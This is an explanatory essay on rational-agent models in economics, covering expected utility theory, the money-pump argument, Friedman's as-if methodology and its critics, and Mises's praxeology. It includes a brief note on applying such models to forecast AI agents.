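# Rational-agent models in economics and what they teach about predicting AI agents

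## The rational agent of economic theory

The rational-agent model is the standard model of choice in economics. It describes an agent (a person, firm or machine) that has consistent preferences and beliefs and picks the option with the highest expected utility, a kind of average explained below. Economists use the model to work out how shoppers respond to a price, how savers divide their money between shares and bonds, and how bidders behave in an auction. They half-jokingly call the agent *homo economicus* to distinguish it from real humans. Economists have long disputed whether a model of a perfectly rational agent can predict the behavior of people and firms that are not perfectly rational.

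Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* traces the model to the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Economists adopted it only in the 1870s, and by the early 1940s few still supported it. A new version published in 1944 revived it, and Moscati's *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (2016) dates its dominance in the economics of risk from the early 1950s to the 1990s. Experiments since the 1970s have produced solid evidence against it, but economists have not accepted any alternative as widely. It remains the main model in finance and in game theory, the study of how agents choose when their results depend on one another's choices.

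### Preference and utility

An agent prefers A to B when it ranks A above B, and is indifferent between them when it ranks them equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers regard a preference as a judgment that explains a choice, while many economists use the word for a pattern in the choices themselves.

Suppose a diner prefers fish to pasta, pasta to soup, and fish to soup. Anyone can then rank the dishes from worst to best and assign 1 to soup, 2 to pasta and 3 to fish. That numbering is a utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The numbers 1, 2 and 500 would work equally well, because so far only their order matters. Economists call such a utility function ordinal.

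Decision theorists today usually use "utility" to mean only a measure of preference, not money or pleasure. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill used the word to mean pleasure or happiness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. In the modern sense, a person who would rather give 100 dollars to charity than spend it on dinner gets more utility from the gift, by definition. An agent that maximizes utility can therefore have generous, selfish or strange preferences.

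### Expected utility

Most choices have uncertain results, and a ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose among gambles. The missing idea, averaging over the possible outcomes, came from the study of games of chance. In 1657 the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens considered a player who picks one of two closed hands, one holding three shillings and the other seven. Huygens valued the game at five shillings, the average payoff.

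In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, devised a game that exposed a problem with this rule, and in 1728 Gabriel Cramer simplified it. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails. The prize is 1 écu (an old French coin) if tails comes on the first toss, 2 if it comes on the second, 4 if it comes on the third, and it keeps doubling with each further toss. The first possibility adds 1 × 1/2 to the average payoff, the second adds 2 × 1/4, and the third adds 4 × 1/8. Each possibility adds half an écu and there are infinitely many of them, so the average payoff is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay a fortune to play.

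According to Moscati, Cramer answered that people value money by the use they can make of it. A hundred million gives more satisfaction than ten million, but not ten times as much. Cramer suggested taking the square root of a sum of money as its value to the person who gets it. On that assumption, the game is worth a little under 3 écus.

The same square root gives a simple worked case. An agent can have 36 dollars for certain, or it can toss a fair coin for 0 or 100 dollars. The toss pays 50 on average, so an agent that cared only about average money would take it. But the utility of 36 is 6, since 6 × 6 = 36. The toss gives an even chance of utility 0 or utility 10:

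0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

This figure is the toss's expected utility: the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The sure 36 dollars has a utility of 6, which is more than the toss's 5, so the agent takes it. It would take any sure sum above 25 dollars. The agent is cautious only because of the shape of its utility function. Falling from 36 dollars to nothing lowers its utility by 6, while rising from 36 to 100 raises it by only 4.

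Daniel Bernoulli based his own theory on the same observation about money. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, he wrote that a poor man usually gets more utility than a rich man from an equal gain. He allowed for exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs two thousand ducats more to buy his freedom.

When outcomes are uncertain, the best choice depends on the gaps between utilities as well as their order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Getting wet has a utility of 0, staying dry while carrying the umbrella has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, and leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, their order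 is the same, but taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

A theory of choice under risk needs to measure how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, and gambles provide a way to do this. For example, a traveler might like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then offer a lottery between those two cities and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveler is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The end points are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, and the traveler's choices would all be the same. For the same reason, utilities can't be compared between people. Two travelers can have identical utilities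 for the three cities even if one would love to visit Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

### The four axioms and the theorem

All of this assumes that the agent judges a gamble by its average utility. Why should it? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave an answer in their 1944 book, the source of the model's revival. They started from preferences among lotteries and asked what those preferences must be like for expected utility to describe them. In its modern form the answer consists of four conditions, or axioms:

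- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery with some chance of A to the same lottery with B in A's place.

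Independence is the least obvious of the four conditions. An agent that prefers coffee to tea should also prefer a coin toss between coffee and water to a coin toss between tea and water. Both tosses give the same chance of water, so the water should not affect the comparison. Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed this condition but never stated it. *Nash was a first to axiomatize expected utility* (Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues, 2016) credits John Nash and Jacob Marschak with stating it first.

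The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. This function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved what follows if an agent meets the axioms, not that any real agent does. The agent doesn't have to calculate anything, because the utility function is a summary of its preferences and need not exist anywhere in the agent's head.

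Critics also dispute each axiom as a standard for ideal agents. For completeness, the Stanford Encyclopedia raises the question of whether anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Continuity implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars. Many people recoil at that, though they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Many people also violate independence in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, and they do not feel foolish afterwards.

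Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, like a raffle with a hundred tickets, but a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has only a personal judgment about the weather. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases by inferring people's beliefs from the bets they prefer. Someone who would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize must think heads more likely. Savage gave a longer list of axioms and proved that an agent that meets them acts on a single set of probabilities and a utility function. The "consistent beliefs" in the definition of the model come from this result.

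### The money pump

The theorem doesn't explain why an agent should obey the axioms. The best-known argument for obeying them is the money pump, according to which an agent with inconsistent preferences will pay money and get nothing in return.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay 1 dollar to swap any option for one it prefers. The agent starts with A, and a trader offers it C in exchange for A and 1 dollar. The agent accepts because it prefers C to A. It then pays a second dollar to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The agent now has what it started with but is 3 dollars poorer, and nothing in its preferences prevents another round.

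Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a new professor who pays a dean three bribes of 20 dollars to swap among three contracts that differ in rank and salary. The professor ends up with the first contract again, 60 dollars poorer. The example goes back to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Circular preferences can have ordinary causes. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so prefers one to two and two to three for health. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three.

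Gustafsson concedes that the simple pump works only on an agent that does not take its own later choices into account. An agent that knows the whole sequence can reason backwards. If it ever holds B, it will pay to return to A, so accepting B would leave it holding A again, 3 dollars poorer than at the start. It therefore makes the first trade and keeps C, having paid 1 dollar for something it prefers to A. Gustafsson answers with more elaborate pumps that also exploit agents with foresight, and uses them to defend completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity he finds only something close to a money pump.

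Even if the money-pump argument is sound, it shows only that an agent with inconsistent preferences loses money when a trader exploits the inconsistency. How often real agents meet such a trader, and whether they revise their preferences after a loss, are empirical questions.

### Advice, description and prediction

The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes three uses of the model. It can serve as advice, in which case a walker with the first set of utilities ought to take the umbrella. It can serve as a description of the mind, in which case the claim is that the walker actually weighs something like probabilities and utilities before leaving the house. Or it can predict that walkers will carry umbrellas when rain is likely, whatever goes on in their heads.

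Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. If a man agrees that a lottery ticket is a bad buy but buys it anyway, the model's advice was sound even though its prediction was wrong. If a psychologist showed that walkers never multiply anything and just copy their neighbors, the model would be wrong about how walkers decide, but it could still predict what they do if the neighbors watch the forecast. Much of the quarrel over rational agents comes from people attacking one claim while their opponents defend another.

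The axioms aren't enough to predict what an agent will do, because they restrict only how its preferences fit together and leave open what it wants. A forecaster who knows only that a walker maximizes expected utility cannot tell whether she will carry an umbrella. The forecaster also needs to know how likely she thinks rain is and how much she minds getting wet.

The question matters for artificial intelligence because the field borrowed the economists' model. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, quotes the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman as saying that "AI researchers aim to construct a synthetic homo economicus". Naudé adds that machines, like people, have limited information and computing power, so they too will fall short of the ideal. Forecasters have nonetheless applied the model to systems that nobody has built yet,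 and some have argued that sufficiently capable AI will act as an expected-utility maximizer because any other agent would be open to avoidable losses. The value of such forecasts depends on when a model of a perfectly rational agent can predict the behavior of an imperfectly rational one, which economists have long debated.

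## Friedman's case for judging models by their predictions

Milton Friedman, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the most influential contribution to that debate. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), he argued that economists should judge a model by how well it predicts, and that false assumptions are no objection to a model that predicts well. *Friedman's 1953 essay and the marginalist controversy* (2009) traces many of his ideas to a 1940s dispute over whether real businessmen behave like the firms in textbooks.

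### The quarrel over how firms decide

In the textbook theory, a firm maximizes profit by comparing marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, with marginal revenue, the extra income from selling it. If one more chair costs 40 dollars to make and brings in 50, the firm should make it. It should keep expanding until the two figures are equal, because each chair after that loses money. Economists call this reasoning marginalism. They adopted it in the 1870s, and Cowen (2026), in *The Marginal Revolution*, calls that change the most important revolution in economics.

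In 1939 the Oxford economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported how businessmen at 38 firms said they set prices. A high proportion said they estimated a product's average cost and added a percentage. Mongin (1997), in *The Marginalist Controversy*, points out that the sample was unrepresentative. The finding was still awkward for the theory that firms maximize profit, since a firm following this rule would do so only by accident.

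Richard Lester, an American labor economist, made a broader attack in 1946. A minimum wage had raised labor costs in the southern United States relative to the North around 1940, yet employment in some of the affected industries then grew more in the South. Lester asked firms in a questionnaire how they reacted to a rise in their relative costs. Their most common reaction was to make production more efficient, followed by adopting labor-saving equipment, increasing sales efforts, and changing the price or quality of the product. Cutting output and employment, as the competitive textbook model predicts, came last. Lester also saw that a firm able to become more efficient as soon as wages rise must have been passing up profits before.

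Fritz Machlup replied on behalf of the marginalists later that year. By Mongin's account, he distrusted questionnaires because they reach unrepresentative samples and produce ambiguous answers. He also argued that Lester's evidence counted only against the simplest model, in which a firm under perfect competition considers only the short run. Almost any other marginalist model could fit the evidence.

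Machlup's best-remembered reply was an analogy with driving. A theory of how a motorist overtakes a truck has to include the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the car's possible acceleration, even though an actual driver just sizes up the situation and goes. Machlup (1967) later complained, in *Theories of the Firm*, that readers had missed half the point, which was about what such a theory can predict. When fog comes down, the theory predicts that traffic will slow, but not what the new speed will be or whether any particular driver will slow down. The prediction also requires a crowded road, because the drivers of just a few cars may all happen to be confident.

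Neither man persuaded the other, though they became colleagues and good friends. Machlup called the result a draw because marginalism stayed in the textbooks while the journals filled with research on alternatives.

### Friedman's argument

Friedman objected that most of the participants asked whether businessmen consult schedules of marginal cost and revenue, when they should have asked whether prices and employment move as the theory predicts. In a footnote he credited Lester with citing some evidence of the right kind, on how employment responded to minimum wages in the United States and to a government plan in Germany. Only one other participant had discussed this evidence. Friedman also warned in the footnote that Machlup came close to turning the theory into a tautology, a statement that is true whatever happens.

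Friedman started from the view that the purpose of a science is to predict things nobody has observed yet. These can include past events. If a theory implies that something happened in 1906, a search of the records would test it. He thought economists should reject a theory if its predictions fail often, or more often than a rival's.

Friedman argued that economists cannot test a theory by comparing its assumptions with reality, separately from testing its predictions. People are tempted to try because good evidence about predictions is hard to get in economics. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the color of each trader's eyes. Everyone agrees that economists may ignore eye color but not costs. Costs make more difference to what traders do, but an economist can learn that only by seeing whether including them improves the predictions. On Friedman's view,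 an assumption is therefore realistic enough if the theory predicts well enough for the purpose at hand.

Friedman went further and argued that an important theory must leave out nearly everything about the situations it covers, because it explains a great deal with very little. This led to his most notorious line, "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". He added in a footnote that unrealistic assumptions don't guarantee a significant theory.

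### The ball, the leaves and the billiard player

A body that falls in a vacuum for t seconds covers s = ½gt² feet, where g is about 32. By this formula, a ball dropped from a 64-foot roof lands after 2 seconds, since ½ × 32 × 2² = 64. The ball actually falls through air at a pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch, but it still lands at very nearly the predicted time, so we can treat it as if it fell in a vacuum. The formula is useless for a feather falling through the same air, so we can't tell from the air pressure alone whether the formula will work.

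Friedman also considered a ball falling from 30,000 feet to 20,000 feet. The air is much thinner there, so the assumption of a vacuum is closer to the truth, but the formula is less accurate than it was for the ball dropped from the roof. It gives a time of 25 seconds and a final speed of 800 feet per second. A real ball takes noticeably longer, because air resistance increases with speed.

Friedman used the leaves on a tree to show that a hypothesis can attribute impossible mental feats to its subjects and still predict well. He supposed that the leaves are arranged as if each one tried to get as much sunlight as possible and could move at once to any free position. This hypothesis correctly implies that in the northern hemisphere leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree, and less so if something shades that side. Leaves don't try to do anything, but they grow and survive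 better in the sun, so the result is the same as if they had chosen their places.

Friedman had already used the billiard player in a 1948 paper with the statistician Leonard Savage. An expert player makes shots as if he knew the geometry and mechanics of the table, judged every angle accurately by eye, and calculated very quickly. Nobody believes that he does this, but we trust the hypothesis because he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't reach much the same result some other way.

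These cases are less alike than Friedman's presentation suggests. The formula for the ball leaves out a real force because the force is too weak to matter. The leaf and billiard hypotheses each assume a process that does not exist, and they succeed because a different process produces the same result. But the real process has its own limits. If someone builds a wall on the south side of a tree, leaves that could move at will would rearrange themselves by evening, while real ones need at least a season of growth. The billiard hypothesis is also harder to disprove than the others, because it covers only experts, and people count as experts only if they play well.

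Friedman held that firms, in a wide range of circumstances, behave as if they maximized their expected returns with full knowledge of their costs and of demand. He likened a businessman who says he prices at average cost to a billiard player who says he "just figures it out" and then rubs a rabbit's foot. He compared surveying businessmen to asking people in their eighties for the secret of long life, although he allowed that surveys can suggest new hypotheses. He defended the claim about firms by arguing that competition removes those that stray too far from such behavior, and that economists had applied the claim countless times without contradiction.

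Friedman admitted that this record of success was extremely hard to document, and Mongin's history gives reason to doubt how hard economists had looked for contradictions. The theory of monopoly contains a precise formula for the markup:

(P − MC) / P = 1 / e

P is the price, MC is marginal cost, and e is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If e is 4, the markup should be a quarter of the price, so a product with a marginal cost of $30 should sell for $40. At a 1953 conference, the economist Richard Heflebower persuaded most of his American colleagues that cost-plus pricing was compatible with profit maximization. He had evidence that margins rose and fell with the business cycle, but according to Mongin, he did not make even a crude attempt to check them against the formula.

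### Whether a false assumption is a false prediction

Paul Samuelson of MIT named Friedman's doctrine the "F-twist" in 1963. He distinguished a mild version, in which a theory's unrealistic assumptions do not count against it, from a strong version, in which they count in its favor. He rejected both on logical grounds. A theory implies whatever it assumes, because every statement implies itself. A theory that assumes managers calculate marginal cost therefore also predicts that an observer will find them doing it. If the managers don't, one of the theory's predictions has failed, which is a defect even when its other predictions succeed.

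Friedman's best defense is that he asked a theory to be right only about the class of phenomena it is meant to explain, and a theory of prices is not meant to explain how managers make decisions. He also pointed out that the line between assumption and implication depends on the user's purpose. An economist who wants to predict a pattern of prices may assume that firms seek monopoly power, but a prosecutor who wants to prove a conspiracy has to reach a conclusion about what the firms were doing. He added that success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the other.

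The defense holds up if economists fix the class of phenomena beforehand, since otherwise they can put any failure outside the class. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, adds that nobody can compare an assumption with reality directly. For example, to test whether people have transitive preferences, a researcher has to derive what they would choose in an experiment and then watch them choose. On this view, Friedman and his critics both test theories by their implications but disagree about whether the behavior of individual managers counts as evidence or only the behavior of markets.

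### What "unrealistic" means

The philosopher Ernest Nagel pointed out in 1963 that people call an assumption unrealistic for different reasons. It may leave things out, as every statement does; it may be false, or very unlikely given the evidence; or it may describe a pure case that never occurs, such as a frictionless surface. Friedman's remark about eye color is a good defense of leaving things out, but Lester complained that the theory contained a false claim. Mäki makes the same criticism by separating the whole truth from nothing but the truth. A theory that omits eye color is incomplete, while one that assumes firms have knowledge they lack is also partly false.

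Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, sorted assumptions by the work they do. Suppose that an economist writes "assume that the government balances its budget". The sentence could be any of the following:

- A negligibility assumption, which claims that some factor has too little effect to matter. Here the claim is that a deficit would make no noticeable difference to the result.
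- A domain assumption, which limits where the theory applies. The theory then covers only countries with balanced budgets.
- A heuristic assumption, which simplifies the reasoning at an early stage. The economist plans to bring deficits in later.

Whether Friedman's dictum holds depends on the kind of assumption. A negligibility assumption can be true. Air has almost no effect on a ball dropped from a roof, so a theory that neglects the effect contains no falsehood to excuse. For a domain assumption the dictum is backwards, because the less often the condition holds, the less the theory covers. A theory that applies only to governments with balanced budgets applies nowhere if no government ever balances its budget.

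The assumption of perfect rationality can also serve in any of these roles. An economist might mean that people's mistakes are too small or too scattered to affect a market price, that the model covers only people who make few mistakes, or that they will add mistakes to the model later. Each meaning requires different evidence, and economists rarely say which they intend. A defender of the model can also start by claiming that mistakes don't matter and, when the evidence goes the other way, retreat to claiming that the model was only ever about careful people. Friedman could reply that predictions still decide whether a factor is negligible. He would be largely right, but he would be conceding that the assumption was a testable claim about the world.

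### Simon on approximation

Herbert Simon, who studied how people decide with limited information and computing power, split Friedman's hypothesis into three claims: businessmen want to maximize profit, they can work out how, and prices and quantities end up at the levels that maximize profit. Friedman allowed the claims about businessmen to be false as long as the claim about prices and quantities was true. But in 1963 Simon objected that nobody had ever observed whether firms were at their profit-maximizing positions, and that an economist is no better able to find that position than the firm is. The claims about businessmen are, if anything, easier to check than the claim about prices and quantities.

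An economist can test the theory without locating the maximum, because the theory also predicts the direction of change, such as a rise in the price of cigarettes after a rise in the tax on them. Machlup had defended the theory this way. But a test of direction is weak, because a firm that adds a fixed percentage to its costs will also raise its price after a tax increase, so the result can't show which theory is right.

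Simon regarded idealizations, which are assumptions known to be false that keep a model simple, as a necessary evil. He thought they were tolerable when conditions close to the assumed ones lead to results close to the predicted ones. Friedman also wrote of assumptions as approximations that need only be good enough for the purpose, but the two differed over how to tell whether an approximation is good enough. Friedman's high-altitude ball is a problem for anyone who measures closeness by air pressure alone, since the air was closer to a vacuum but the prediction was worse. A physicist who understands air resistance would have expected that, which supports Simon's view that it helps to know how an assumption is false.

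### Rival readings of the essay

Many economists and philosophers, including Hausman (2007) in *The Philosophy of Economics*, read Friedman as an instrumentalist, someone who treats theories purely as tools for prediction. Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics" ("F53")*, argues that Friedman's line about significant theories and unrealistic assumptions doesn't fit this reading. An instrumentalist has no opinion on whether assumptions are realistic, so has no reason to praise unrealistic ones. A realist, who wants theories to be at least approximately true, would hardly praise them either.

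Hoyningen-Huene blames much of the confusion on Friedman's scare quotes. He counted 173 sets of them in 41 pages, and about half of the essay's uses of "assumption" are inside them. Readers can tell that Friedman doesn't mean the word in its usual sense, but Friedman never says what he does mean. Hoyningen-Huene proposes that he meant the ideal types of the German sociologist Max Weber, which he knew of through the Chicago economist Frank Knight. An ideal type is a deliberately one-sided picture that isolates the features relevant to a problem. Friedman uses the term for the perfectly competitive firm and the monopolist, and he says that an economist may treat the same company as either one, depending on the question. Physicists use idealized models too, and Hoyningen-Huene thinks that using them doesn't make someone an instrumentalist or a realist in either field.

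Mäki calls the essay an "F-Mix", a pool of ambiguous and partly inconsistent ideas from which readers can assemble several positions. One of his examples is Friedman's treatment of monopolistic competition, the theory of firms that sell similar but distinct products, such as brands of toothpaste. Friedman complained that economists had adopted the theory because it seemed realistic, and that it could not define an industry and so could explain little about one. But he did not show that his preferred models predicted better. Mäki proposes a realist version of the essay, in which unrealistic assumptions become claims that certain causes are too weak to matter. He says this version is partly a rewriting and isn't an attempt to recover what Friedman really meant. Friedman did little to clarify his meaning, since he had a policy of not answering critics. When he reread the essay about fifty years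 later, he found it basically right.

A forecaster who reads Friedman as an instrumentalist can judge a model only by its track record. If she follows Mäki's reading, she also treats the model as a claim about which causes matter, and she can investigate that claim before relying on the model somewhere new.

### Looking under the hood

Hausman (2012), in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, objects to Friedman by comparing a theory to a used car. A good used car drives safely, comfortably and cheaply, and a road test would be enough to judge it if the test could cover every trip the buyer will ever make. Since it can't, looking at the engine helps the buyer judge how the car will do on other roads and in other weather. Economists likewise can never check all of a theory's predictions, so examining its assumptions helps them judge whether it will work in a new case, and where to look for the fault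 when it fails.

Friedman's billiard player can illustrate the argument. On a table 100 inches long and 50 inches wide, the ball is halfway between the long cushions and 75 inches from the far end. The player wants to bounce it off one long cushion into the far corner pocket on the opposite side. If we ignore spin and the ball's width, the ball leaves the cushion at the same angle at which it arrived, so it should hit the cushion 25 inches further along the table. It travels 25 inches across and 25 along to reach the cushion, then 50 across and 50 along to the pocket. The as-if model predicts that an expert will aim at that point, and we can suppose that this prediction has been right a thousand times.

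Now suppose that damp has warped the table, and the right point to aim for is 21 inches along. The as-if model treats the player as using the correct formulas and accurate estimates, so it predicts 21 from the first shot. A forecaster who knows that the player relies on habits formed on flat tables will predict that the player aims at 25 at first, misses some shots, and gradually shifts toward 21. The thousand earlier shots can't show which forecast to trust, because both forecasts are 25 on a flat table. Which one is right depends on how the player produces the shots. If the player were a machine that measured the surface and calculated each path, the as-if forecast would be right.

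Novices raise a similar problem. The model predicts that any player will aim at 25 inches, but a novice's shots will scatter widely around that point. Friedman limited the hypothesis to experts, which excludes novices but leaves the forecaster to decide who is an expert. If a player has a long record, the forecaster can decide from that alone. For someone with six months of practice, or a champion at a different game, the forecaster needs to know how people acquire the skill and how well it transfers.

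Friedman could reply that we should watch some shots on the warped table and revise the model's range. He wrote that the circumstances in which a hypothesis works are part of the hypothesis, and that we will keep revising them with experience. This helps people who can wait for results, but not someone who has to make a forecast before the first shot. Robert Lucas later made a similar objection to economists who used past data to forecast the effects of new policies. Friedman also wrote that success with one class of phenomena gives us some confidence about another, depending on how closely related we judge them to be. But it is hard to judge how closely play on a warped table is related to play on a flat one without some idea of how people play billiards.

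One of Friedman's examples shows the difficulty. To predict the effect of a cigarette tax on prices, he would treat the cigarette companies as perfect competitors selling an identical product. The same model would have failed under the price controls of World War II. Costs rose while the legal price did not, so perfect competitors would have cut production, but the companies increased it substantially. Friedman wrote that economists would doubtless have recognized the problem in advance. He explained that each company wanted to keep its market share and its brand's prestige, and that the excess profits tax passed much of the cost of doing so to the government. He did not cite any record of how the model had done under earlier price controls. An economist could have recognized the problem in advance only by knowing what the companies were trying to do.

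## Mises's case for deducing economic laws from the concept of action

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises thought economists could deduce the laws of their subject from the fact that people act to achieve goals, whatever those goals are. He called this science of human action praxeology. He wanted a starting point that nobody could deny, and held that no observation could count against a law correctly deduced from it, so economists had no need to test such laws. Friedman, by contrast, tolerated false assumptions and judged theories by their predictions.

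### The action axiom

Murray Rothbard, an American follower of Mises, gave a short account of the method in *Praxeology* (1976). The action axiom is that human beings act, that is, they choose means to reach goals. A reflex such as a knee jerk is therefore not an action. Rothbard drew several conclusions from the axiom. Someone who acts must prefer the result he expects to what would happen otherwise, and he must believe that his means will work. He cannot know the whole future, since acting would make no difference if he did. He also has too few means for all his ends, if only because his time is limited.

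The axiom does not require anyone to be sensible. In *Human Action*, Mises (1949) described a peasant who wants a good harvest and may perform magic rites, light a candle to a saint or buy better fertilizer. All of these count as actions because the peasant believes they will help.

Praxeologists defend the axiom by arguing that denying it is an action. A person who sets out to refute it has chosen a goal (refuting it) and a means (an argument). The German economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe extended this defense in *Economic Science and the Austrian Method* (1995), arguing that nobody could observe a world without action, because observing is also an action.

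This is a good reply to anyone who says that nobody ever acts, but praxeologists need to show more than that. A critic who argues shows that one person is acting at that moment. She can still consistently say that much of what people do is habit or reflex. Mises also wrote in 1957 that reasoning cannot satisfactorily demonstrate that other people pursue ends, as the philosopher Scott Scheall points out in *The Vacuity of Ludwig von Mises's Apriorism*.

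If the axiom is true and the deductions contain no mistakes, the conclusions must be true. Hoppe's examples include the laws that both parties to a voluntary exchange expect to gain and that a minimum wage above the market wage causes involuntary unemployment. He thought testing such laws made no more sense than measuring triangles to check the Pythagorean theorem.

Mises also argued that history could not test economic laws. A chemist can combine copper, sulfur and oxygen repeatedly, and copper atoms are interchangeable. But economic events have many causes, and nobody can change one while holding the others constant. On this view, Lester's finding that employment grew in some southern industries after a minimum wage was introduced could not count against the economic law about minimum wages, because some other change must have hidden the minimum wage's effect.

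### Deriving diminishing marginal utility

According to the law of diminishing marginal utility, the more units of a good a person has, the less one unit is worth to them. People often explain this by satiety, since the tenth spoonful of ice cream may be less enjoyable than the ninth. Mises rejected that explanation because it rests on psychology. He thought the law followed from the nature of action. Rothbard worked through the derivation in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, using a man with six horses and a scale of ten possible uses. The table groups the steps by what supports them.

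| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. A farmer uses horses as means to his ends. | The axiom, applied to an observed case |
| 2. He has ten uses for a horse, ranked from 1 (most important) to 10, and each takes exactly one horse. | Added factual premise |
| 3. He has six horses, too few for all ten uses. | Added factual premise, though Rothbard makes scarcity part of the definition of a good |
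| 4. The horses are interchangeable to him. | Definition of a supply of one good |
| 5. He serves higher-ranked uses first. | Definition, if "higher-ranked" means "what he would choose first"; otherwise a factual premise |
| 6. The six horses serve uses 1 to 6. | Logic |
| 7. If he loses any one horse, he gives up use 6. | Logic, provided that his ranking stays the same and horses can change jobs |
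| 8. The marginal utility of a horse is the rank of the use he would give up. | Definition |
| 9. That is the sixth use if he has six horses, the fourth if he has four and the first if he has one. The more horses he has, the less one is worth to him. | Logic |

To illustrate step 7, suppose use 6 is pleasure riding and the farmer loses the horse that led the wagon. He moves the riding horse to the wagon and stops riding for pleasure. The argument does not measure utility. A horse that serves use 3 is worth more than one that serves use 6, but there is no answer to how much more.

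The derivation is valid, but its definitions rule out most possible counterexamples. If the farmer is fond of one horse, step 4 makes that horse a separate good with a supply of one. It is easier to find a counterexample to the second step. Suppose that plowing is his most important use but takes two horses, while carrying the mail takes one. With one horse, he can only carry the mail. A second horse lets him plow, so it is worth more to him than the first. Rothbard answers such cases by changing the unit, and the law does hold for pairs of horses. But it then doesn't help predict what a farmer will pay for horses he buys one at a time.

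In 1977 the philosopher Robert Nozick raised a different objection to step 4. Austrians such as Rothbard hold that people's choices show what they prefer, but never that they are indifferent. Yet the horses are interchangeable only if the farmer is indifferent among them. Nozick argued that without indifference, Austrians cannot define a unit of a good, and so cannot state the law.

Hoppe replied in 2005 with the case of a mother who sees her two equally loved sons drowning and can save only one. By saving Peter, she shows that she prefers saving a son to saving none, but not that she prefers Peter to Paul. In the same way, a farmer who sells the nearest horse is choosing between six horses and five. The reply preserves the derivation, but a bystander who sees only the rescue can't tell whether the mother was indifferent or had a favorite without knowing how she saw the choice.

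The finished law also predicts very little unless someone supplies the ranking. Rothbard imagined a man who owns cows and horses and ranks all their uses on one scale. If he had to lose one animal, he would give up a horse when he had three cows and four horses, but a cow when he had two cows and three horses. Both results follow from a scale that Rothbard made up, and a neighbor with different needs might do the opposite. Rothbard accepted that nobody can predict the man's choices with certainty, except that they will follow the law.

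Other economic laws need further facts about people. Rothbard added the premise that people value leisure and reported that Mises thought this premise broadly empirical. The Mises Daily essay *Mises on Mind and Method* explains that people who found work no burden would still be acting. Economists assume that work is a burden because they see that it usually is. Mises held that such facts only determine which problems economists study and that the reasoning remains a priori.

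In Hoppe's more exact account of the procedure, the economist combines an understanding of action with a description of a particular world and deduces what follows. The result is certain for any world that fits the description, but whether ours fits is a question of fact. His minimum-wage law shows how much can depend on the description. In the standard textbook model of a town with a single large employer, the employer holds wages down by hiring fewer people, and a moderate minimum wage can raise employment. That employer acts as purposefully as any other, so the law also needs a premise about competition for workers, which economists have to check by observation.

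### How Mises, Rothbard and Hoppe justified the axiom

The three men largely agreed about economics but gave different reasons for believing the axiom. Mises drew on the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that the mind brings certain concepts to experience and could not make sense of experience without them. Mises thought action was such a concept. Without it, he wrote, we would see motions but no buying or selling, and we would see coins only as round plates of metal.

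Rothbard, who called himself an Aristotelian, rejected the idea that the mind imposes laws on reality. He thought we learn the axiom from experience, including our inner experience of choosing. He also thought it was so general that anyone who hears it sees that it is true. He was willing to call it empirical in a broad sense, but he did not think an experiment could overturn it.

Hoppe returned to Kant and classified the axiom as synthetic a priori, meaning a truth about the world that neither logic alone nor observation establishes. A common objection to Kant is that the way our minds work doesn't guarantee that the world is the same way. Hoppe answered that minds belong to people who act, and that acting connects the mind to the world. *The Compatibility of Hoppe's and Rothbard's Views of the Action Axiom* (Stolyarov, 2007) argues that the two views do not conflict.

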